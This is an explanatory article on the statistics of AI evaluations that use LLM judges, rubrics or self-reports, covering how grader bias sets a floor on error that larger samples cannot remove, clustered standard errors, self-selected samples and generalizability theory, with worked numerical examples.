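# Sample size and systematic bias in AI evaluations that use graders, self-reports or rubrics

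## What a graded evaluation measures, and the two ways it can be wrong

An evaluation of an AI model is a set of tasks that testers give the model to measure what it can do or how it behaves. If each task has a single right answer, a short program can mark the answers. Medical advice, essays and explanations of a codebase have no answer key, so a person or a second language model has to judge them, usually against a list of written criteria. In other studies, researchers ask people how much a model helped them, or ask the model how sure it is. All of these results contain error, only some of which shrinks as the researchers collect more data.

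Suppose a team gives a model 1,000 questions. An LLM judge (a large language model that does the grading) uses a rubric, the written grading criteria, to mark each answer correct or incorrect. It passes 660 answers, and the team publishes a score of 66%, plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. This score estimates how often the judge passes the model's answers, and some of the answers it passes may be wrong. Most readers, however, will take the score as an estimate of how often the model answers correctly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes this target as θ = Pr(Z = 1), where Z is 1 for an answer that is truly correct. The share of passes estimates p = Pr(Ẑ = 1), where Ẑ is the judge's verdict. When the judge makes mistakes, θ and p generally differ.

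### The steps between the truth and the percentage

A benchmark holds a few hundred or a few thousand of the questions its builders might have written, and a different selection would have produced a somewhat different score. Whether that matters depends on what the team wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two targets that evaluators tend to confuse. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the report, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs a wider interval to account for chance in which questions were selected, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark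 accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Here θ stands for generalized accuracy, since most headline claims are about more than one list of questions.

The model's answers vary too, because language models pick their words partly at random. A second run through the same questions can therefore give a different score. Setting the temperature (the control for that randomness) to zero does not remove the variation entirely. One reason is that the way a provider batches requests can change the output, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on AI measurement.

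The grader can also misapply a sound rubric. *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, uses GPT-5 as its grader. The researchers checked GPT-5 against two oncology fellows, who had independently graded the same 40 questions with 424 criteria.

The rubric can also introduce error. In PanCanBench, the grader adds up the points for the criteria that an answer meets, subtracts any penalties, and divides by the maximum for that question. Somebody must also choose a pass mark to turn that fraction into "correct" or "incorrect". A rubric that omits something important, such as a warning about a drug interaction, lets answers without it get full marks, however carefully the grader works. NAAIMES warns that once evaluators decide to automate grading, they come under pressure to measure whatever a machine can score easily.

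### Terms

Papers on this subject use several names for the same thing (an LLM judge is also called an "autograder" or a "verifier"), so it helps to define terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target quantity | The true value that the evaluators want to estimate | The share of a model's answers that are correct |
| Grader | Whoever or whatever assigns the score | A teacher, or an LLM judge |
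| Rubric | The written criteria and point values that a grader applies | Two points for the right drug, minus one for a dangerous dose |
| Self-report | A measure that comes from asking the person or model under study about itself | A programmer's estimate that an assistant saves her five hours a week |
| Reference label | A score from the most trusted available source, which serves to check other graders | A specialist's verdict on one medical answer |
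| Sensitivity | The share of correct answers that a grader passes | 90 passes among 100 correct answers: 90% |
| Specificity | The share of incorrect answers that a grader rejects | 70 rejections among 100 incorrect answers: 70% |

Like people, models can give self-reports. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared two OpenAI models' stated confidence with their accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test. When a well-calibrated model states 70% confidence on a set of questions, it gets about 70% of them right. Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy.

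A reference label is the best label available, but it can still be wrong. The PanCanBench researchers compared the judge with each of two oncology fellows in turn and averaged the results, so that neither fellow was the final authority. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, assume that human graders either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure, and treat the outcome as the truth. Sensitivity and specificity have no definite value without an assumption like this, because both depend on knowing which answers are correct.

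With these terms the judge in the example can have definite error rates. Let its sensitivity be 90% and its specificity 70%, the pair that Lee and colleagues use for their own illustration, and let the model's true accuracy be 60%. Of the 1,000 answers about 600 are then correct, and the judge passes 540 of them. About 400 are incorrect, and the judge passes 120 of these as well, which makes 660 passes in all. In symbols, with q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity:

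p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66

So the published figure is six points too high. This hypothetical judge has constant error rates, but a real judge's rates can shift with the model or the subject being tested.

### A heavy scale and a jittery scale

A person who weighs exactly 70 kg owns two bathroom scales. One always reads 72 kg. The other gives readings that scatter around 70 kg with a typical deviation of 2 kg. A single reading from either scale is typically off by about 2 kg. After 100 weighings, the average from the second scale will probably be within 0.4 kg of the true weight, but the average from the first will still be 72 kg.

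The heavy scale has bias, which is the difference between the average result of a procedure over many repetitions and the target. With θ̂ for the estimate and E for the average over repetitions,

Bias(θ̂) = E[θ̂] − θ

That comes to +2 kg for the heavy scale and +6 percentage points for the invented judge. The jittery scale has variance, the average squared distance of the results from their own average:

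Var(θ̂) = E[(θ̂ − E[θ̂])²]

The formula for bias includes the true value θ, but the formula for variance does not. A scale's owner can therefore estimate its jitter from the readings alone, but needs an object of known weight to discover that it reads heavy. In a graded evaluation, the reference labels serve as the known weight.

The standard error is the square root of the variance of an estimate, which puts it back into kilograms or percentage points. For the mean s̄ of n independent scores sᵢ, the usual formula is

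SE = √[ Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

and when every score is 0 or 1 this is very nearly

SE = √[ s̄(1 − s̄) / n ]

For 660 passes out of 1,000 it gives √(0.66 × 0.34 / 1,000) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. Because n stands under a square root, the team would need four times as many questions to halve it. The 95% confidence interval is

s̄ ± 1.96 × SE

which here runs from 63.1% to 68.9%. (The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which the averages of many independent scores approximately follow.) If the team repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain E[θ̂], the procedure's own average result. For an unbiased procedure that average is also the target. For the invented judge it is 66%, and the true accuracy of 60% lies outside the published interval. With 100,000 questions the interval would narrow to 65.7–66.3%. On the heavy scale, whose readings never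 differ, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 72 kg to 72 kg.

Most instruments have both random error and bias, and their mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. Some LLM judges, though, hardly vary when they grade the same answers again. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, had Claude Opus 4.5 grade the same 30 answers five times, and the verdicts were unanimous on 99.2% of 510 rubric items. In *Rubricon* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics automatically, GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs. Neither figure shows whether the verdicts were right, so both papers checked that separately. *SWE Atlas* compared 200 rubric gradings with human ones, and *Rubricon* used expert labels on more than 3,400 pairs of response and criterion.

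*CalibratedRubric* (2026) appears to contain a real example of LLM judges being systematically too lenient. On JudgmentBench, human graders gave a positive label in 47.1% of cases, and LLM judges did so in 55.6% to 62.9%. The humans may have been too strict, but asking the same judges again would not close the gap.

### What the ordinary error bar covers

The formulas for the standard error and the interval are much older than language models. In 2024 most published scores on question-and-answer benchmarks still had no error bar, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to supply one. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from an unseen and infinite "super-population" of questions. The score on question i is

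sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

where xᵢ is the model's average score on that question and εᵢ is a random part with a mean of zero, which arises because the model answers differently from one attempt to the next. If σᵢ² is the variance of εᵢ, the variance of the overall score is

Var(s̄) = (Var(x) + E[σᵢ²]) / n

Var(x) reflects which questions happened to come up, and E[σᵢ²] reflects how the answers happened to fall. Dividing by n shrinks both.

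Miller also corrected errors in how people used these formulas. The report on Meta's Llama 3 models applied the formula for 0-or-1 scores to fractional scores, which tends to make the interval too wide. When questions come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, the simple formula makes the interval too narrow. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, the proper standard error was about three times the simple one. The article also gives a formula for how many questions a comparison needs.

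Miller's model has no term for grader error. If the team enters the invented judge's verdicts as the scores sᵢ, the mean over the super-population is 66%, the rate at which this judge passes answers, and the interval is valid for that rate. The interval also accounts for the judge's randomness, since a verdict that might change on a second call adds to the spread of εᵢ. But the net six points of wrong passes are part of xᵢ, spread over the questions, and the model cannot separate them from the answerer's skill. Lee and colleagues criticize frameworks of this kind for assuming that the evaluator supplies true labels. That assumption is mostly harmless for Miller's own examples, because benchmarks such as MATH and HumanEval check answers against a key or run the code, but it is much less harmless when a language model does the grading.

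The practice has nevertheless carried over. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most existing pipelines either treat a judge's output as ground truth or apply rough remedies, such as combining the verdicts from several prompts. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) presents a software library that turns a table of scores into confidence intervals and significance tests. The library takes the scores as given, and Chandrahas notes that it cannot correct for inconsistencies in the evaluation procedures that produced them. The same limit applies to a judge's bias, which is already in the scores when the library receives them.

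Many published intervals account for even less of the uncertainty than Miller's. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that MLE-bench and PaperBench report a standard error across reruns of the same tasks. An interval based on reruns leaves out uncertainty from the choice of questions, and Messing advises readers to treat it as a lower bound on the uncertainty. SWE-bench and Tau-bench report scores without an interval.

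The effects of the wording of the judge's instructions and the choice of judge are harder to classify. They would count as variance if the team drew a new judge and a new prompt for every repetition. In practice, a team picks one of each, and that choice affects all 1,000 verdicts. Running the judge again does not reveal these effects because, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out, repeated runs at a fixed prompt measure the randomness of the judge's output and hold the phrasing constant.

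Messing simulated the consequences with 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. Three judges scored each match under five versions of the prompt, and the target was the average over all fifteen combinations. Ordinary 95% intervals from a single judge and prompt did reasonably well with 100 matches. With 2,000 matches, they contained the target only 78% of the time, because the larger sample narrowed them around the average for one combination. The target did not include human opinion, so any error shared by all three judges would add to the error measured here.

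NAAIMES therefore asks evaluators to report a standard error or interval with every result and to check the grader against human judgements on a representative sample. Both cost money, and an evaluator with a fixed budget has to decide whether to spend it on more questions, more answers to each question, more graders or more reference labels. That decision depends on which errors a larger sample of each can reduce.

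## How total error divides into variance and bias

To compare ways of spending a budget, an evaluator needs one number for how wrong a score is likely to be. Statisticians usually take the mean squared error: the squared distance between the estimate θ̂ and the target θ, averaged over many repetitions of the evaluation. With μ for E[θ̂], the proof that it equals variance plus squared bias takes three lines:

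θ̂ − θ = (θ̂ − μ) + (μ − θ)

E[(θ̂ − θ)²] = E[(θ̂ − μ)²] + 2(μ − θ) × E[θ̂ − μ] + (μ − θ)²

E[(θ̂ − θ)²] = Var(θ̂) + Bias(θ̂)²

The middle term of the second line is zero because an estimate's deviations from its own average cancel out, so E[θ̂ − μ] = 0. The square root of the total is the root mean square error, which is in percentage points again. Because the two parts add as squares, the larger one makes up most of the total. A standard error of 3 points and a bias of 4 points give a root mean square error of 5 points, and cutting the standard error to 1 point lowers it only to 4.1 points.

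### Why the error stops falling

The case against relying on a larger sample rests on three premises:

1. The mean squared error of an estimate is its variance plus its squared bias.
2. The variance of an average of n verdicts falls in proportion to 1/n.
3. If the procedure stays the same, its bias does not depend on n.

It follows that the root mean square error falls towards the size of the bias as n grows, and never goes below it.

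On average, the invented judge gives 66% to a model whose true pass rate is 60%. Its bias is 6 points at every sample size n, and its variance is 0.66 × 0.34 / n.

| Questions | Standard error (points) | Root mean square error (points) | 95% intervals that contain the truth | Verdicts from an error-free grader that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 | 7.6 | about 75% | 41 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 6.2 | about 2% | 63 |
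| 10,000 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 0% | 66 |

With 100 questions, the interval extends 9.3 points either side of the score, so it contains 60% unless the score is above 69%. With 1,000 questions, it extends only 2.9 points, so it contains 60% only if the score is 63% or lower. A score that low is about two standard errors below the average score and occurs about once in fifty tries.

The last column gives an effective sample size, the number of error-free observations that would be as accurate as the actual data. A grader that never erred would have a mean squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 / m on m questions. Setting that equal to the judge's mean squared error and solving for m gives the figures above. As the judge marks more answers, m approaches 0.24 / 0.06², or about 67, so a perfect grader marking 67 answers would typically be as accurate as this judge marking an unlimited number.

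Squared bias equals variance when 0.2244 / n = 0.0036, at n of about 62. Variance accounts for most of the error on shorter tests, where adding questions is worthwhile, and bias accounts for most of it on longer ones. The crossover depends heavily on the judge. For a judge with a bias of only one point, it would be at about 2,400 questions, so adding questions to a benchmark of ordinary length could still reduce the error.

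Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, argue that leaderboard operators overlook this floor and run more comparisons whenever rankings look unreliable. The researchers simulated tournaments among 30 models. When the schedule was uneven, rankings from raw win rates or simple average scores stopped improving well short of the true order, even at the largest sample sizes. Rankings from a statistical model that included terms for the judges' biases came closer with less data. A simulation cannot show how high the floor is on a real leaderboard, because its designers choose the biases. The team also applied both methods to MT-Bench, a real benchmark with GPT-4 as a judge. Even with all the data, the two methods ordered about one pair of models in ten differently, and the paper has no outside ranking to show which order was right.

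### Whether more data can change the bias

For a plain average of verdicts, the premise about bias is a matter of arithmetic. Each verdict on a randomly drawn question has the expected value p, and so does the average of ten such verdicts or of ten million. The bias does depend on the model under test. Lee and colleagues rearrange the formula for the expected score to show how:

E[p̂] − θ = (1 − q₀) − θ(2 − q₀ − q₁)

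For the invented judge, the right-hand side is 0.3 − 0.4θ, so the score is 18 points too high at a true accuracy of 30% and 6 points too low at 90%. At 75% the bias is zero, because the judge wrongly rejects 7.5% of all answers and wrongly passes another 7.5%. The same judge can therefore overstate a weak model's accuracy and understate a strong model's, and a team that knows only the score can't tell how far off it is.

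The arithmetic also assumes that every verdict comes from the same procedure. Large projects often break that assumption. Suppose a team has two specialists who can mark 200 answers, and their pass rate is one percentage point too high. Their result has a root mean square error of 3.6 points, nearly all of it from chance. The team then decides that 200 answers are too few and hires general annotators to mark another 1,800, with a pass rate eight points too high. The standard error falls from 3.4 points to 1.0, but the bias of the pooled score rises from 1 point to 7.3, and the root mean square error doubles to 7.4. Specialists who mark all 2,000 answers themselves may do no better if they grow tired and start to skim. In such cases bias grows with n, which strengthens the argument against the larger sample.

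Some estimators have a bias that shrinks as n grows. For example, an analyst who estimates variance from a sample by dividing by n rather than n − 1 gets a result that is too small by a fraction 1/n on average, which hardly matters once n is in the hundreds. Such biases usually arise when an analyst puts noisy estimates through a non-linear formula, such as a ratio or a square.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives an example of both kinds of bias. The paper uses the squared correlation across past product changes to measure how well a change's effect on an evaluation predicts its effect on real users. In one simulation, the true value was 0.5, the measurements contained as much noise as signal, and there were 200 past changes. The ordinary squared correlation was 0.37 too low on average, because noise in the measurements weakens the correlation. An estimator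 that subtracts the noise was 0.03 too high. More past changes would bring the second bias towards zero but leave the first about the same, since each additional change would be measured with the same amount of noise.

The corrected score that Lee and colleagues recommend for LLM judges behaves like the second estimator. It is exactly unbiased if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are known. If the team has to estimate them, some bias remains. More reference labels shrink it, but more verdicts from the judge alone would not remove it. For a judge whose sensitivity and specificity both equal q, the correction reliably beats the raw score once the number of reference labels is well above 2q/(2q − 1)². This threshold is about 3 for q = 0.9 and 110 for q = 0.55, where the judge does little better than chance.

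Only the bias that would remain with unlimited data sets a floor on total error. The raw score, a plain average of verdicts from an unchanging judge, keeps all of its bias however large the sample.

### When the observations are not independent

The 1/n rule for variance assumes that every new verdict brings fresh information. Questions that share a passage of text bring less, because a model that misreads the passage tends to get several of them wrong. If questions come in groups of m and scores within a group have correlation r, the variance of the average over all n questions is

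Var(s̄) = (σ² / n) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

where σ² is the variance of a single score. Take 1,000 questions in 100 groups of ten, with r = 0.3. The factor in brackets is 3.7, so the invented judge's standard error is 2.9 points instead of 1.5, and the 1,000 questions are worth 270 independent ones. Adding passages would still shrink the variance at the usual rate. Adding questions about the same 100 passages would achieve very little: with an unlimited number of them, the standard error would only fall to 2.6 points.

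Verdicts from several LLM judges on one answer are not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between models that were individually accurate. Choosing the most accurate models for a panel of judges therefore makes it more likely that two judges who are both wrong will give the same wrong answer.

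Dependence therefore makes the error fall more slowly than the simple formula predicts. However quickly the variance falls, the error cannot be smaller than the bias, because variance cannot be negative.

### When the sample selects itself

The hypothetical judge grades a random sample of questions, but many data sets in AI evaluation are not random samples. Users choose whether to rate a chatbot's reply, and volunteers choose whether to join a study. Meng (2018) derived an exact formula for the error this causes in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*.

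Give each of the N members of a population a value y, say 1 for a chat that satisfied the user and 0 for one that did not. Give each member a marker R as well, which is 1 if the member ends up in the data. The sample average equals the population average of R × y, divided by the population average of R, which is the sampled fraction f = n/N. Subtracting the true average leaves the covariance of R and y, divided by f. Because R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √[f(1 − f)], and the error becomes

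ȳₙ − ȳ_N = ρ × √[(1 − f) / f] × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and the value of y, and σ is the standard deviation of y. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. The formula holds however people came to be in the sample, because it only rewrites the left-hand side. In a simple random sample, ρ is zero on average and typically about 1/√N in size, which produces the familiar 1/n rule.

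Suppose a company has a million chats, of which 60% satisfied the user. Satisfied users rate 12% of their chats and dissatisfied users rate 8%. The company collects 104,000 ratings, and 69.2% of them are favourable, 9.2 points too many. The correlation ρ is only 0.064, which most researchers would call negligible. For a random sample from a million chats, however, it would be about 0.001, so the company's error is some 64 times the standard error that a random sample of that size would have. The effective sample size comes from the same quantities:

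n_eff ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

For the company this is about 28, so a researcher who got honest answers about 28 randomly chosen chats would typically be as close to the truth as the company is with its 104,000 ratings.

Meng's formula contains a factor that shrinks as f grows and reaches zero when the data include the whole population. A larger sample may still not reduce the error, because ρ can rise and offset the smaller factor. In the example, a campaign that raised both response rates tenfold, from 1.2% and 0.8% to 12% and 8%, would raise ρ from 0.019 to 0.064 and leave the error at 9.2 points. The error depends on the ratio between the two response rates, which has to move towards one only as the data approach a full census.

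Meng applied the formula to the 2016 US presidential election. Data from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large survey of voters, implied a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and appearing in the data. With a correlation that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would have estimated his support no more accurately than a random sample of about 400. Meng could calculate the correlation only because the election revealed the true result. Everyone in a sample has R = 1, so the sample contains no direct information about ρ, just as a judge's verdicts contain none about its error rates.

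### The vaccine surveys

Covid-19 vaccination gave statisticians another rare chance to check large surveys against an official count. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, 2021) compared three online surveys with figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on adults who had received a first dose. One survey recruited people through Facebook for the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University, the Census Bureau ran another, and the polling company Ipsos ran the smallest for the news site Axios.

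| Survey | Typical sample | Error in mid-May 2021 (points) | Error if the CDC figure is off by up to 5% | Random respondents who would do as well, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 | 14 to 20 | about 9 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 | 11 to 17 | about 13 |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 | 1 to 7 | about 140 |

The last column divides 0.25, the largest possible variance of a yes-or-no answer, by the square of the error. An error of 17 points therefore corresponds to a random sample of at most 0.25 / 0.17² people. Bradley and colleagues themselves calculated an effective sample size below 10 for Delphi–Facebook in April 2021, a reduction of 99.99% from the 250,000 who answered each week. For the Census Bureau's survey, the reduction was over 99% by May.

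The intervals around the two large surveys' estimates were very narrow and centred on the wrong values. The 95% intervals from Axios–Ipsos contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves, while those from the Census Bureau's survey missed it in almost every wave. Ipsos recruits its panel by post from a list of addresses and lends tablets to people who have no internet at home. The Delphi–Facebook sample consisted of active Facebook users, and even after weighting, people without a college degree were under-represented by nearly 20 points. Under-representation by education cannot be the whole explanation, because the Census Bureau weighted by education and race and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Differences in question wording may also explain some of the gap, since Axios–Ipsos asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine, with "yes, I have"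 as one of the answers.

Surveys in India and Germany showed a similar pattern. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compared the international version of the Facebook survey in India with a much smaller one by the polling firm CVoter. Both gave vaccination rates above the official count, and the larger survey was further off. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys of adults under 60 with the official rate. Of these, 29 differed significantly from it and 24 of those were too high, so pooling all the surveys would not have cancelled the error. The median absolute error was 9.8 points.

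The designers of the Facebook survey disputed an early version of the analysis, which had put the effective sample size of its 250,000 responses at 20. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) agreed that the survey overestimated vaccination, but said they had built it to spot local outbreaks and follow trends, where a steady bias does little harm. They calculated that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did in late March 2021, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. Bradley and colleagues' published figures support them on this point, with the rank correlation between the survey's ordering of the states and the CDC's rising from 0.31 in March to 0.78 in May.

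Reinhart and Tibshirani's evidence on trends is weaker. They found a high rank correlation over time within each state, but the share of people who have had a first dose can hardly fall, so any survey with rising estimates would do well on that test. The survey's national error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so it overstated the speed of the campaign as well as its reach. Still, they are right that an effective sample size is specific to the question being asked, and Meng makes the same point about data quality in general. The survey ranked the states well because its bias was similar enough from state to state to largely cancel out, and comparisons between AI models rely on bias cancelling in the same way.

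Reinhart and Tibshirani's other objection, which matters more for graded evaluations, is that Meng's formula assumes the recorded values are true, but people misreport. Bradley and colleagues treat ρ as a measure of bias from any source, but once respondents give wrong answers it is hard to know what the correlation refers to. It is clearer to separate selection error from errors in the scores. The average recorded score differs from the target by the selection error in Meng's formula plus the average error in the scores themselves. A team that tests a model on every question in a benchmark has f = 1 and no selection error for that benchmark, yet the invented judge would still add six points to the model's score. In the chat ratings example, both errors could occur, and they could add up or partly cancel.

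### What a small, biased study can still show

An error floor of six points makes some claims untenable but doesn't affect others. The invented judge would pass 30% of the answers from a model that got every question wrong. If it passes 66 answers out of 100, the 95% interval runs from 57% to 75%, so the model is almost certainly getting some questions right. If the model had got every question wrong, the judge would have to pass more than half of all wrong answers to produce that result, and a sceptic could probably rule that out by reading a dozen of them.

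The same reasoning works for comparisons. Suppose the judge marks 100 answers from each of two models and passes 42 from one and 72 from the other. The difference is 30 points, with an interval from 17 to 43. The judge may be more lenient with one model than with the other. Schultzberg shows that if the judge's sensitivity and specificity each differ by at most η between the two sets of answers, this changes the expected difference by at most η. If the models were equally good, one of those rates would have to differ by at least 17 points to produce even the low end of the interval. If the team can justify a limit of 5 points, the second model is better. The true gap is also probably wider than 30 points, because a judge with these error rates shrinks real differences to 0.6 of their size.

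A team with 100,000 answers from each model and an observed difference of 2 points has weaker grounds for its conclusion. Its confidence interval extends less than half a point on either side, but a 2-point shift in the judge's leniency between the models could produce the whole difference. The smaller study has a much larger standard error, but its conclusion would hold under any bias its critics could reasonably propose. Setting a limit on that bias requires evidence other than the scores, such as reference labels for a sample of both models' answers.

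## Which errors average out when questions, answers or graders are added

A data set of 3,000 scores can come from one grader marking one answer to each of 3,000 questions, or ten answers to each of 300 questions. It can also come from three graders each marking the same 1,000 answers once, or from one grader marking 300 answers ten times each. A paper could report n = 3,000 in all four cases, but the results would not be equally precise, because extra questions, answers, graders and repeat verdicts average out different errors.

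### Repeated answers and related questions

Asking the model the same question again averages out only the randomness in what the model writes. If it answers each of n questions K times and the team averages the K scores, the variance of the overall score is

Var(s̄) = (Var(x) + E[σᵢ²] / K) / n

where Var(x) still reflects the choice of questions. Miller works through a case in which answers score 0 or 1 and the model's chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Var(x) is then 1/12 and E[σᵢ²] is 1/6. A second answer to every question cuts the total variance by a third, four answers cut it by half, and six cut it by five-ninths. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of questions takes as many answers as asking every question twice, and cuts the variance by half instead of a third.

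Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness. If the model then always gives its more likely answer, it passes every question on which its chance of passing was above one half and fails the others. Var(x) rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance with one random answer per question, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it. The change can also add bias. If the chances are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the average score rises from 67% to 75%. For multiple-choice questions that need no reasoning, Miller recommends scoring the model by the probability it assigns to the right option, which removes the randomness without changing the model's behaviour.

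Answers to the same question are correlated, like questions about one passage. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this by adding a term for each pair of scores from the same group c:

SE_clustered = √[ SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ]

When the scores in a group tend to be high or low together, the products of pairs of their deviations from the overall mean are mostly positive. Miller calculated the standard error with and without these products, using real results of Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio of the first standard error to the second gives the number of independent questions that would be as informative.

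| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ simple error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise score than its size suggests, because it has only 588 passages. Similarly, two tests in Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) each contain 30 questions in six wordings, and the analysis counts 30 independent units in each test, not 180.

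### When every grader scores every answer

An evaluation with several graders needs a model that includes them. Call a question together with the model's answer an item, and suppose that each of k graders scores each of n items. The score that grader g gives to item i is

Y_ig = μ + a_i − b_g + e_ig

where μ is the overall average, a_i is how much better than average the item is, and b_g is the grader's severity, the tendency to score everything lower. The residual e_ig contains whatever is left, such as one grader's dislike of one particular answer. If these parts are independent, the variance of the average over all nk scores is

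Var(Ȳ) = σ_a² / n + σ_b² / k + σ_e² / (nk)

A severe grader lowers all n of their scores by the same amount, so adding items does not reduce the middle term. Because all the graders score the same items, adding graders does not reduce the first term.

In this example, scores range from 0 to 100, and the standard deviations are 20 points between items, 5 for severity and 15 for the residual. With 100 items and three graders, the three terms are 4, 8.3 and 0.75, so the standard error is √13.1, or 3.6 points. The last column below adds a 4-point bias that all possible graders share.

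| Items | Graders | Standard error (points) | Root mean square error with a shared bias of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 30 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| Unlimited | 3 | 2.9 | 4.9 |

Multiplying either the items or the graders by ten requires 3,000 scores, but adding graders reduces the standard error much more in this example. This is because differences in grader severity account for almost two-thirds of the initial variance. If the graders had all been equally severe, adding items would have reduced the standard error more.

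The ordinary error bar leaves out severity, because severity moves all the item averages together and adds nothing to their spread. If the team averages the three scores on each of the 100 items and applies the usual formula to those averages, it gets a standard error of 2.2 points instead of the true 3.6. With 1,000 items, it gets 0.7 points instead of 3.0.

Having the same three graders mark everything again would help very little. Repeat marking can reduce only the part of the residual that changes from one occasion to the next. Even if it removed the whole residual, the standard error would fall only from 3.6 to 3.5 points.

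The team could change who marks what instead. If a different grader from a large pool gives each of the 300 scores, the severities average out across all 300, and the variance becomes

Var(Ȳ) = σ_a² / n + (σ_b² + σ_e²) / (nk)

With 100 items and three new graders for each, the standard error is 2.2 points, as low as when 30 graders each mark every item. Crowdsourcing can come close to having new graders for each item. At the other extreme, an LLM judge that marks a whole benchmark is a single grader (k = 1).

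### When a grader's severity counts as bias

Suppose one grader scores five points lower than the average grader. As with the choice of judge and prompt, this error is bias if every repetition of the evaluation would use the same grader, and part of the variance if each repetition would draw a new grader from a pool. Averaged over the pool, a fixed grader's squared bias equals the variance in severity between graders (25 in the example), so calling the error bias or variance does not change the expected total error. If the team claims only to report this grader's opinion, the grader's severity is not an error.

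The shared bias of 4 points in the table is common to the whole pool of graders, for example because every available grader scores long answers too highly. Drawing new graders from that pool can't reduce it.

This way of dividing up error comes from generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on measuring behaviour. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, explains the theory's central idea that a score comes from a sample of the items, judges and occasions that the evaluators might have used, and is dependable only as far as it generalizes to all of them. Evaluators first run a "G-study", a pilot in which several graders score the same items, to estimate each variance component. Then, in a "D-study", they put those estimates into a formula like the one above to compare possible designs.

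Before either study, researchers have to decide which features of the evaluation are random, meaning another repetition could have used different ones, and which are fixed. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) has both kinds. Every form of the writing test includes the same two types of task, so task type is fixed. The prompts within each type and the raters (two humans and seven AI systems) could have been different, so both are random.

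An LLM judge is harder to classify. Messing treats the choice of judge as fixed because teams usually pick one deliberately. However, Messing's intervals also allow for other judges the team could have picked. They are therefore too wide for a claim about one fixed panel, and in simulations they contained the panel's own average 99–100% of the time instead of 95%. A reader who wants to know how good the model's answers are, regardless of who grades them, needs the wider interval.

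### Where the variance lies in real evaluations

Messing estimated the variance components for AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Three LLM judges assessed 141 responses from four models. Differences between the judges' overall averages accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements about particular items for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5% on its own, but its effect varied between judges, and that variation accounted for 12.4%.

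In this safety application and in another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than those that included all the components. Messing projected that using three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error for AILuminate by 49%, at nine times the cost. Adding two more prompts and running every combination eight times would cost 120 times the original amount and reduce the standard error by only another 5%.

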